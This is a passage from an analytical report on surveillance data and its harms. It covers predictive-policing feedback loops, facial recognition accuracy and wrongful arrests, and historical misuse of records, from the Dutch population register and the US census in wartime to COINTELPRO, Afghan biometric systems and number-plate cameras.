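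This was a simulation, and part of the gap between arrests and drug use may reflect where drug crime actually happens. In HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum notes that the comparison assumes drug users commit drug crimes where they live, and street dealing may be more concentrated than use. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it excluded drug crimes from its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. With that reply, PredPol answered the charge against its own practice but also conceded that some police records are unsafe to learn from.

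Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that such a loop can run away even when police record crime honestly. In their model, one officer chooses between two areas each day, with odds set by the number of crimes already on record in each. A visit to area A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to area B 11% of the time. If each area has half the records, the next recorded crime will come from B with probability 11/21, or 52.4%. Once B has 60% of the records, that probability is

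(0.6 × 0.11) / (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 62.3%.

B's share of new records always exceeds its share of old ones, so in the long run B gets all the patrols, even though it has only slightly more crime. If both areas have the same crime rate, the final split depends on the starting records and chance, and the system never detects that the rates are equal.

If the areas start with 100 records each and no record ever expires, B would need trillions of crimes to build a ten-to-one lead at these rates. The loop has a larger effect when the rates differ more and old records expire. In simulations with Oakland data and expiring records, the model eventually sent every patrol to the busier of two neighbourhoods. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 57% of them there.

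Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because residents can call the police no matter where the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports don't remove the loop, but the remaining error can be small. When reports carry half the weight, their formula gives the busier Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of patrols instead of 57%. Their simulation of PredPol itself, however, remained unstable even with many reports.

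Their correction is to discard some of the data. If police go to A 90% of the time, the operator discards 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 of the rate and B 0.1 × 0.9, which are the same. The operator can instead keep every crime and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. Both methods assume that police discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail where this assumption doesn't hold.

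Later research has complicated both results. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders ran a trial in Los Angeles and found similar arrest rates for people of colour whether software or human analysts chose the areas. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts it replaced, but the founders didn't look for feedback over a long period. Residents' reports can also mislead. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes work on Bogotá in which Akpinar and colleagues found that a model trained on victims' reports overlooked crime in districts where fewer victims went to the police.

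Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers where crime has recently clustered. PredPol was generally more accurate and fairer, but the gap between neighbourhoods grew over time in every scenario. A longer crime history made hot spots policing more accurate but less fair between racial groups. Widening the records from aggravated assault to all crimes made PredPol less accurate in most scenarios and moved its focus from Black neighbourhoods to white ones. The simulation treated recorded crimes as the only crimes and ignored any deterrent effect of patrols, so it supports the claim that results depend on the data better than it predicts what would happen in Baltimore.

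### Too many alerts, and targets who adapt

Suppose investigators can check 100 alerts a day, and their system produces 100, of which ten are correct. New data raises the total to 1,000, of which 15 are correct. The system now misses fewer cases, but if the investigators pick 100 alerts at random, they find an average of only 1.5 correct ones a day instead of ten. They lose nothing if the system can reliably put its best alerts first, so more data does the most harm when the operator has no good way to rank the alerts.

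Investigators' attention was scarce in August 2001. Jonas and Harper recount that the FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The bureau classed the lead as routine, which gave the agent 30 days to open a case. Schneier (2006) wrote in *Data Mining for Terrorists* that "throwing more hay on the pile" doesn't make a needle easier to find. Having a person review each alert may not solve the problem either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used by governments and found that staff sometimes followed the rules for human review so loosely that the review had no effect.

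The people an operator is looking for may also change their habits once they know what it collects. PCLOB notes that terrorists take steps to hide their communications. The most careful ones disappear from the data first, so the records an operator adds can increasingly describe everyone else. This doesn't always happen. The September 11 hijackers used their real names for driving licences and bank accounts. Adapting also hinders the target. Zazi and his associates abandoned the subway plot when they learned that the government was watching them, which was a better result than any gain in accuracy.

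### Can newer models find the signal?

Better software can sometimes find signals that older methods missed. The sharp fall in the proportion of the Met's facial recognition alerts that are false is good evidence of this. But faces are a favourable case, because developers can train the software on huge numbers of labelled photographs and officers can often check a match on the spot.

Language models weaken one of Jonas and Harper's arguments, that there are too few past terrorists to learn a pattern from. A model that has learned about explosives from general text doesn't need files on hundreds of past bombers to recognise that Zazi's emails, which asked how to mix certain ingredients, were alarming. The low base rate remains a problem, as it does for companies that scan chatbot conversations. A model that wrongly flags one in a million harmless messages would still raise about 1,000 false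 alarms a day if it scanned a billion messages daily.

A second model could check those alarms far more cheaply than investigators can. If it wrongly upheld one in 100 false alarms, and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, about ten false alarms a day would remain. If the same ambiguous wording misled both models, the second check might remove very few.

No model can recover information that the data doesn't contain. An annual income of A$26,000 could belong to someone who worked all year or someone who worked for six months, so a better model could at best estimate how likely each is from that figure. A more capable model trained on skewed police records may also reproduce the skew more closely. The Baltimore results are consistent with this, since PredPol was the more accurate system and its bias grew faster. But PredPol's method was over a decade old by 2026, so those results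 are weak evidence about the newest models.

An operator can find out whether new data helps by investigating a random sample of people, including some the system didn't flag. Random patrols would also break the feedback loop in Ensign and colleagues' model. Random sampling works well for common problems such as benefit errors. But if only one person in a million is a terrorist, the operator would have to investigate about ten million people to find ten, so it may never learn how many its system misses.

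## Does more accurate facial recognition make people safer?

Facial recognition has improved greatly as developers have trained it on more faces. Some critics had asked for software that worked equally well on everyone, but others thought such software would be more dangerous than the faulty kind.

### Unequal errors and how developers reduced them

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In two standard sets of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a developer could score well on them without noticing the problem.

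Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all released new versions within about seven months. By August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

*Gender Shades* tested how well software guesses someone's sex, which is a different task from identifying them, so it couldn't show how often a police search would pick the wrong person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does test identification software, and its 2019 study of differences between groups used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

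The software's misses depend heavily on picture quality, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, and a camera that underexposes dark skin can cause more of them. False matches, which link photographs of two different people, are more common for some groups than others even when the photographs are excellent. This can happen when developers train the software on too few faces from one group. In one example from *Face Recognition*, a presentation of NIST's work (Grother, 2026), one in 16 searches for East Asian women produced a false match, compared with about one in 1,300 for East European men.

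Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, thinks critics have mistaken a technical fault for a moral one. In *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (2022), he blames most of the bias on too little data and poor lighting, which engineers can fix. US border officers used software to compare travellers with their passport photographs, and its error rate for women fell from 1.7% in 2017 to 0.2% in 2019. Citizenship, the closest thing to race in the border agency's records, had a negligible effect. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that NIST found some search algorithms whose false matches didn't differ detectably between groups.

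Baker is right that unequal errors aren't inevitable. But a police force still has to choose one of the better algorithms, and NIST's 2019 study used no photographs from video surveillance.

### Critics who didn't want it fixed

Some opposition to fairer software came before *Gender Shades*. Nabil Hassein, a programmer who wants to abolish police and prisons, had heard Buolamwini describe wearing a white mask so that software would detect her face. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017) sympathised with her but asked who would gain if the software recognised Black people reliably. Baltimore police had already used facial recognition to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein thought being hard to recognise gave Black people some temporary protection from the state, and that campaigners should demand a ban on police use instead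 of better software.

His argument depends on his view that no technology under police control will benefit Black people. Someone who thinks the police sometimes protect Black victims of crime has a reason to want the software to work. Inaccurate software is also unreliable protection, because it protects people only when it fails to recognize them. If it makes more false matches for one group, members of that group are at greater risk of arrest.

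Collecting the missing data can itself be exploitative. The AI Now Institute describes an effort to gather face scans from Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta in exchange for five-dollar Starbucks gift cards.

*The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020) predicts that accurate software might be more dangerous than inaccurate software, because people in power would want to use it more often. It also notes that the FBI could search about 640 million photographs but held only 145 million fingerprint records. *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, also by Hartzog and Selinger, opposes the technology whoever it is used on, because people can't easily hide or change their faces, cameras are cheap, and governments already hold huge numbers of photographs with names attached. Hartzog's later article, *Normalizing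 Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, argues that even harmless uses get people accustomed to the technology and so make mass surveillance more likely.

Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, came to share part of this view. Its *Facial Recognition Technology* warns that face surveillance poses greater risks to civil liberties as it becomes more accurate.

### Posed photographs and street cameras

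On good photographs, the best software now makes very few errors. NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, with a false match in one of every 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the database, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Developers still compete on these tests, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top result in August 2026.

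Facial recognition is harder with street cameras because people turn their heads, stand far away or move out of the light. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes NIST tests in which 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate on carefully posed photographs, but none were that accurate on unposed ones.

That gap has since narrowed. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same videos of people who weren't posing. The table shows the share of people each algorithm missed.

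| Video | Best of 2015 | Best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 9% | 0% |
| Public space | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 35% | 5% |
| Television and news footage | 62% | 20% |

Each test allowed a fixed number of false matches, such as ten in the ten hours of public-space video. The results are good evidence that software can now find people in ordinary crowds, but most of the videos showed only 50 to 500 people, and a police force may not have the best algorithm. Hom and colleagues also found that algorithms could recognise people from 300 metres away, but that accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

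Poor images can also cause false matches. Grother shows that a face only 32 pixels wide can get a high similarity score with a stranger's. A detective who searches with a blurred still from a shop camera may get a high-scoring match to the wrong person, even from software that is very accurate on passport photographs.

### From a match to a wrongful arrest

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for robbery in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for almost 30 hours. According to testimony from the Algorithmic Justice League, Michael Oliver lost his job because Detroit police had arrested him some months before Williams, and Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police accused her of carjacking. ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance* lists further cases from 2025. In one, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested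 Angela Lipps on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained.

Each of these arrests also depended on a human mistake. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* found that officers treated matches as evidence of guilt and did little or no further investigation. The Post obtained detailed records from 23 police departments, and 15 of them had made arrests based on a software match, with no independent evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*. In the wrongful arrests the Post examined, officers failed to check alibis and ignored obvious physical differences.

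The usual way of searching for a suspect makes this mistake easy. Software for investigations often returns a list of the closest faces, however low their scores, whereas London's live cameras raise an alert only when a score passes a threshold. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that one algorithm put the right person first in 99.93% of such searches, which compared webcam pictures with a database of 1.6 million mugshots. That figure covers only searches for people who were in the database. If the culprit isn't in it, every face the software returns belongs to an innocent person. So if half of culprits are on file, even a perfect algorithm's first choice will be wrong half the time.

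A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more people who look like the culprit. Suppose that, at a fixed similarity threshold, the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every ten million comparisons. If the culprit isn't on file, a search of 100,000 faces has about a 1% chance of a false match, and a search of 12 million has about a 70% chance. (This assumes that the software compares each face separately, which some algorithms don't do, according to NIST.) The police could raise the threshold as the database grew, but they would then miss more of the people they were looking for.

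Baker argued in 2022 that there had been very few false arrests, and that police could largely prevent them by confirming each match, perhaps just by having the investigating officer look at the two faces. Comparing the faces this way is a weak check, because the software has already searched millions of people for someone who resembles the suspect. Grother says that software is also far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, rushed or untrained. An alibi or a phone's location is a better check, because it doesn't depend on the resemblance. Baker was right that an effective safeguard is simple, but the Post's findings show that many departments weren't using one.

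Nobody knows how common these arrests are. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) reports that the Post had found eight cases and thought they were probably a small sample, since most departments don't have to disclose when they use the software. A dozen or so known cases could be a tiny share of all searches. Even so, the American cases are much worse than most of London's false alerts, because London officers meet the person within moments and can usually correct the mistake on the spot.

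### Did better accuracy lead to heavier use?

London's record fits Selinger and Hartzog's prediction. The Met has used its cameras far more often as false alerts have become rarer, though it was also short of money and officers, which may also explain the increase. In the year to September 2025, the cameras gave about one false alert for every 300,000 faces scanned and led to one arrest for every 3,100.

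American immigration officers have also moved from checking faces at the border to checking them on the street. Since 2025 they have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search government records for a match. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said officials had told his committee that they treated a match as definitive, even if a birth certificate contradicted it. If officers do this, better software will reduce the number of people they wrongly detain, but anyone they still wrongly detain will find it very hard to prove the mistake.

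Other evidence suggests that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for heavy use. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 investigation that found at least 117 million Americans in police face recognition networks, when the software was much worse than it is now. As it improved, political opposition still held back its use in some places. San Francisco and other cities banned government agencies from using it, IBM left the business, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police.

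Accuracy probably matters most for live searches of crowds, because these would waste too much of officers' time if most alerts were false. A detective searching for one suspect can tolerate many more errors. Comparing similar police forces that upgraded their software at different times would be a better test than London's trend alone.

### Would reliable detection allow milder punishment?

One reason Jane Bambauer gives for welcoming more reliable detection is that the law can then punish each offender less severely and still deter crime. For example, a fine of £1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of being caught costs an offender £100 on average. If the chance rises to nine in ten, a fine of about £111 has the same average cost. Many people would prefer the second system, which spreads punishment more evenly and ruins fewer lives.

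But a police force can buy better cameras even if no one reduces the penalties. Bambauer herself has warned about this danger. The argument also applies only partly to London's cameras, which find people the police are already looking for and don't detect unreported crimes.

Her second reason is that reliable detection leaves officers less discretion, and a police force can later check how often its alerts were right. But the police still choose who goes on the watchlist, where to put the cameras and which crimes to investigate. Buolamwini and Gebru cite the finding, from the same 2016 investigation, that African Americans were more likely than other people to be subjected to face searches. If police search for members of one group twice as often as another, the first group will get twice as many false matches, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. More accurate software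 would reduce the number of false matches, but the first group would still get twice as many.

The best evidence that the cameras make people safer is the Met's record of nearly a thousand arrests a year. Arresting a violent man is a large benefit. But arrests don't measure crimes prevented, and the police would have caught some of these people anyway. Comparing crime in similar areas with and without the cameras would be better evidence.

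### If the software made no mistakes

The most radical objection to facial recognition would apply even if the technology were perfectly accurate. Stark (2019) argues in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* that the basic fault is attaching numbers to faces at all, because this lends itself to sorting people by race. He would ban the technology for almost every purpose, though he accepts that there may be a case for tools that help visually impaired people. People can use face measurements to sort others by race, but software can match two photographs of one man without assigning him to any race, and Stark doesn't show that such matching makes a society more racist.

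Stark also argues that the technology adds little where other methods work as well. This is persuasive for proving who you are to a website, where a password will usually do, but less so for finding a wanted man in a crowd, because a person can remember only about 5,000 faces, according to Grother, while software can search millions.

Selinger and Hartzog's objection becomes stronger as the software improves. The best algorithm of 2015 missed about one in four people in NIST's public-space video, and the best of 2024 missed about one in 100. This improvement helps police find a violent man in hiding, but it equally helps a vengeful government find a journalist's source or a protester. Williams, who had suffered from a false match, said he would object even to accurate software. He didn't want police to come to his daughters' door because a camera had recorded them at a protest the government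 disliked.

Selinger and Hartzog conclude that people would always be better off without facial recognition. That conclusion is too strong because it gives no weight to the victims of criminals whom police catch with it. Their case for a ban is much stronger where police can search for anyone without a judge's approval or reasonable suspicion, as they say American police could in 2020. A legislature could instead limit searches to serious crimes, require independent evidence before an arrest and make police delete unmatched faces. The software's error rate is easier to predict than whether those limits would last under a government that wanted to remove them.

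## What happens when records reach new hands or new purposes?

Rules about how an operator may use its records bind only people who accept those rules. An invading army can seize the records, the operator can find another use for them, and a thief can copy them. This often harms people who gave their details truthfully for a purpose they had no reason to fear.

### The Dutch population register

During the 1930s the Netherlands completed a register of its whole population. Each municipality kept a card on every resident, with their current address and religion. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) quotes H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics office, who wrote in 1938 that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify local government and help social research, and wasn't planning to use it to find Jews.

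After Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, it left everyday administration to Dutch civil servants wherever it could, according to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a guide from a European network of Holocaust archives. One of those civil servants, J. L. Lentz, ran the national inspectorate of population registers and quickly adapted the system to keep special registers of Jews and Gypsies.

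The existing cards didn't identify everyone the Germans wanted, because the Nazis defined Jews by their grandparents. So in January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, reports that 160,820 people registered, of whom the Nazis counted 140,001 as Jews. Hardly anyone refused, probably in part because the municipal cards would have exposed many of those who didn't register.

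Clerks copied the answers from the forms onto the municipal cards and sent the forms to Lentz's inspectorate, which made two copies of a card index of Jews. One copy went to the German office that chose people for deportation. The German security police didn't want to wait for the index, so they also ordered municipalities to hand over lists of their Jewish residents, and mayors had to report later changes. Trains began to leave the Westerbork transit camp for the death camps in mid-July 1942.

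On 27 March 1943 a resistance group led by the artist Willem Arondeus and the sculptor Gerrit van der Veen attacked the Amsterdam registry. They entered dressed as policemen, drugged the guards and set off explosives among the cards. One of their aims was to stop the Germans from checking forged identity papers against the originals. The fire and the firemen's water destroyed about 15% of the records, and the Germans shot twelve men for the attack.

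The attack probably protected some people who were living on false papers, but it came eight months after the deportations began. It also didn't destroy the lists and card indexes that the Germans already held. Once an operator has copied its records, destroying the originals achieves much less.

### How much did the register matter?

Seltzer and Anderson report that 73% of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Some historians attribute much of the difference to the Dutch bureaucracy, above all its nearly complete population register and an identity card that was hard to forge.

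Croes and Peter Tammes tested such explanations by comparing places within the Netherlands. They matched wartime lists of Jewish residents from 306 municipalities with a memorial book of the dead, and treated anyone missing from the book as a survivor. A victim whose name was misspelt could therefore be counted as a survivor, but the resulting national survival rate was only about 2.5 percentage points too high, much less than the differences between municipalities.

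| Municipality | Jewish residents, October 1941 | Share who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Winschoten | 430 | 12% |
| Rotterdam | 8,368 | 24% |
| Amsterdam | 77,252 | 25% |
| The Hague | 13,829 | 35% |
| Utrecht | 1,908 | 46% |
| Enschede | 1,264 | 52% |
| Tilburg | 326 | 64% |

Every municipality registered its Jews in the same way, so registration can't explain why Jews in Tilburg were five times as likely to survive as those in Winschoten. Croes concludes that it can't explain the low national survival rate either, but this doesn't follow, because comparing places that all had the register can't measure its effect. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 40% of Jews in one town and 70% in another would have survived without the register, and that the register lowered both figures by 20 points. The gap between the towns would still be 30 points, even though a fifth of the Jews in each town had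 died because of it.

The Dutch comparison shows that being on the list didn't determine whether a person survived. Fewer Jews survived in towns where more of the local police were pro-German. In the province of Utrecht, where about half survived, Dutch detectives did most of the hunting for people in hiding. The Germans supervised these detectives loosely, and they let many people go, sometimes for money. The Germans also didn't need a Dutch-style register to kill most of a city's Jews. In Antwerp only 35% survived, compared with 63% in Brussels.

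Croes's own explanation is that the police and their helpers hunted hidden Jews more fiercely in the Netherlands than in Belgium. One group of 54 Dutch Nazis caught about 8,370 Jews for bounties. Croes estimates that at least 28,000 Jews went into hiding in the Netherlands and at least 12,000 of them, or about 43%, were caught. In Belgium, about 30,000 hid and at most 8,240, or 27%, were caught. But if the Dutch hunters had been only as successful as the Belgian ones, about 4,300 more people would have lived. That explains three points of the 33-point gap in survival between the countries. Even if the hunters caught 6,000 more people than Croes's minimum, their greater success would explain only about six points.

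A larger difference is that only about a fifth of Dutch Jews hid, compared with nearly half of Belgian Jews. The register could well have contributed to this, because a person in hiding needed papers that would pass a check. But Croes also describes other historians' explanations. The Germans in Belgium used so much force at the start that they frightened people into hiding early, while in the Netherlands they relied more on deception. The Netherlands also had no large forests or friendly border, and its occupation government was full of committed Nazis. The register probably made the killing faster and more complete, but nobody has shown how many of the deaths it caused.

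The lower death rate among Jewish refugees is weaker evidence against the register than it looks. Seltzer and Anderson note that refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and suggest that they survived by avoiding registration. But Croes found that hardly anyone avoided it, and that German Jews outside Amsterdam were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. In Amsterdam, German Jews held posts on the Jewish Council, which they may have used to delay the deportation of other Germans.

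The Germans and their collaborators found individual Jews through paper records, local knowledge and informers. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* makes this point against some popular accounts, which blame the punch-card machines that an IBM subsidiary supplied to Nazi Germany. Those machines could count how many Jews lived in a German city. About three-quarters of the six million victims lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, often in mostly Jewish communities that nobody needed a machine to find. The museum's argument doesn't rule out the role of the Dutch register, which was itself a set of paper cards.

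The register did harm because it covered everyone and linked each person's religion to their current address. Its accuracy made the harm worse, since outdated addresses would have sent the police to the wrong homes.

### The records left behind in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they inherited an unusual amount of data that foreign governments had paid for. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, examined six systems. Most held fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, which people can't change as they might a name or an address.

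| System | Other data it held | Evidence about Taliban access |
|---|---|---|
| National identity cards | Religion, ethnicity, tribe and job | The Taliban run the system |
| US military biometrics | Work for US agencies | Fighters reportedly captured scanners that stored some of the data |
| Afghan army and police biometrics | Links to criminal records | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll | Addresses, relatives and two character witnesses | Accounts conflict |
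| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' addresses, families and cars | Judges believe the Taliban use it |
| Intelligence agency payroll | Similar personal details of staff | An unnamed former official says the Taliban seized it |

The Taliban control the identity card system. *More Than 800,000 Electronic ID Cards Distributed in Afghanistan* (Rahmati, 2026) reports the authorities' claim that they issued over 827,000 cards in six months, bringing the total to more than 18.3 million.

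A former military commander told Human Rights Watch that Taliban fighters held him for 12 days in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with an American handheld device. They said they would kill him if the scan showed he had been a soldier, but it found no match. His account shows that the Taliban had a working scanner and meant to use it, but not that they had the central database. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy could be life or death in Afghanistan*, an American special operations veteran thought the Taliban might need outside help, perhaps from Pakistan, to access the data on the devices.

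Other cases are more ambiguous. A judge known for her work against domestic violence said Taliban members looked for her at her mother's house, an address she thought only the Supreme Court's payroll system held. They might instead have got it from a neighbour or a colleague. Judges also said that fingerprints had helped officials recognise another judge at a passport office in Bamiyan, but they had learned this from a messaging group. Journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters had used scanners to pick out members of the security forces on buses and kill them, but Privacy International's *Afghanistan* says it isn't clear where the data came from.

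Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the eleven weeks after the takeover, but didn't show that biometric data led the killers to any of them. The former commander saw fighters at checkpoints compare people with printed names and photographs, which would have been enough to catch many. Some later accounts omit these doubts. For example, Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* states that Human Rights Watch had confirmed Taliban control of the army and police biometric systems. According to the original report, access to one was unknown, and a former adviser believed the Americans had removed the servers for the other.

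The main danger in these records is that they are linked, especially where a fingerprint leads to a former job and then to a list of relatives. Because the records were kept, an enemy could inherit them. The army payroll system had to identify a soldier on payday, but it had much less need to keep the names and family ties of the two people who had once vouched for him. In *First Platoon*, the journalist Annie Jacobsen writes that the Pentagon aimed to collect biometrics from 80% of Afghans, which goes well beyond the people who worked for it or threatened it. Kimery (2026), in *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting*, reports a proposal that security agencies should have to justify their need for such technology before they acquire it, which in Afghanistan would have been the last safe time to object.

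### The American census in wartime

Change of purpose, often called function creep, means using data or a tool for something other than what it was originally meant for. It can happen without an invasion. In 1942, the US Census Bureau helped the army round up Japanese Americans, under the same president and constitution as when people had filled in their census forms.

President Taft's proclamation for the 1910 US census promised that people's answers would have nothing to do with military service and couldn't harm them. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, recount that officials later used those answers to prosecute men who hadn't registered for the draft in the First World War. Their excuse was that a proclamation wasn't a law. By 1929, a law prohibited anyone from using census information to the detriment of the people who had supplied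 it.

Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion*, describe how census records lost their legal confidentiality. In 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed opening individual records to investigators. The Census Bureau's director, William Austin, opposed the idea, and its supporters dropped it early in 1940. Austin had to retire the following year. His successor, J. C. Capt, began trying to change the law within days of his appointment. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, he asked for an executive order to bypass the law, and when that failed he arranged an amendment to the Second War Powers Act. Congress passed the act in March 1942, suspending census confidentiality until 1947.

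The bureau had started to help before then. Two days after Pearl Harbor, it issued the first of several sets of figures on people of Japanese ancestry. It later gave the army maps showing how many lived in each city block, and sent one of its senior statisticians to San Francisco to assist with the removal. The figures and maps didn't name anyone, but Kenneth Prewitt, who later directed the bureau, explains in LAist's *Yes, The Census Bureau Helped Make The Japanese American Internment Possible* that officials could still learn which blocks to go to. If soldiers know that one block has 40 residents of Japanese ancestry and the next has none, they have little need for a list of names.

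The bureau denied for decades that it had also released names. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* describes the evidence that it had, which Anderson and Seltzer found in 2007 in the files of the bureau's parent department. On 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the bureau handed them over seven days later. The list covered 79 people, according to HeraldNet. The official reason was a threat against President Roosevelt, but the man who made it had done so 17 months earlier and was in hospital with schizophrenia.

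The quick reply may suggest a well-used procedure, as Seltzer thinks, but a list of 79 people in one area could be quick to compile anyway. The records don't show that the bureau released the names of Japanese Americans elsewhere, and it is unclear whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list. The block maps probably did more harm than the names, since the army used the maps while removing whole communities from the West Coast. The government would probably have carried out the removal without them, though less efficiently. It went ahead even though FBI director J. Edgar Hoover said at the time that nobody had made the security case for mass removal.

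The damage came from the census's reach, its linkage of ancestry to location, and the bureau's retention of individual answers, which it still had three years after people gave them. A planner would have missed this case by estimating q, the chance of hostile use, from the likelihood of a coup or an invasion. Seltzer and Anderson found that in the twentieth-century cases they studied, ambition and professional zeal did more than ideology to make statisticians complicit. Capt, for example, wanted his bureau to receive public credit for its war work.

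### The FBI's secret campaigns

The FBI's COINTELPRO (counterintelligence) programmes, which ran from 1956 to 1971, used information gathered in the name of security against lawful political activity. The FBI first tried to disrupt the Communist Party, then extended its methods to civil rights leaders, opponents of the Vietnam War and other groups. In its 1976 final report, a Senate committee under Frank Church counted more than 2,000 approved actions, including anonymous letters to break up marriages and attempts to get people sacked.

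The FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King changed purpose while the recording equipment stayed in place. The bureau justified the surveillance by the fear that communists were influencing him, then used what it learned about his private life to try to discredit him. In November 1964 it mailed him a tape made from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms. The tape was so dangerous to him because it was authentic, and it came with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

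The FBI also used other agencies' records for its own purposes. The Church Committee described how the FBI obtained a college professor's tax returns, which the tax office had collected to assess his tax, and encouraged an audit. The FBI hoped the audit would distract him while he was planning protests at the 1968 Democratic convention.

By then, FBI headquarters had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. It had investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the main civil rights organisation, for over 25 years, although a report in the first year had found that the organisation tended to avoid communist activities. More accurate information would have helped if the FBI had been willing to accept that finding and close the file. Keeping files open caused much of the harm, because each new official had another chance to find a use for them.

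Some of the FBI's targets, such as the Ku Klux Klan, were violent, and an intelligence service had good reason to keep files on them. But that did not justify writing anonymous letters to people's spouses, and the committee thought many of the FBI's methods would have been intolerable even against the violent targets. The programmes ended only after burglars stole papers from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and sent them to newspapers.

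### Number-plate cameras

Police across the United States now use cameras that photograph every passing number plate and record the time and place. The cameras are good at finding stolen cars and have helped find missing people. Flock Safety, one of the largest suppliers, normally keeps the records for 30 days and lets police forces search records from one another's cameras, so an officer in a small town can look for a car in much of the country.

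In the simplest kind of misuse, someone searches the records for personal reasons. The Wichita Eagle reported in 2024 that the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, had used Flock cameras to look up his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times. He only had to type a false reason into the search form, which took no technical skill.

Some searches had an official purpose that the towns hosting the cameras might not have accepted. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion was legal, for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later published records showing that deputies had opened an investigation into the fetus's death and had asked prosecutors about charging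 the woman. 404 Media also found that local police had run searches for federal immigration officers, who had no formal contract with Flock.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation studied about 12 million searches from December 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds connected with protests. These were a tiny share of the total, and some may have concerned real crimes at protests, so the figure isn't a count of abuses. It may also be too low, because officers often enter a reason as vague as "investigation", and an officer who knows that a search is improper is unlikely to write down why.

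Sharing records between police forces did the most damage in these cases. A town that buys ten cameras to catch car thieves can end up supplying part of a national tracking system. The 30-day limit gave some protection, because a sheriff couldn't look up where the woman had driven the year before. The reporters could discover the searches only because Flock's system logged them, and few paper files ever had a log of searches.

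### Break-ins

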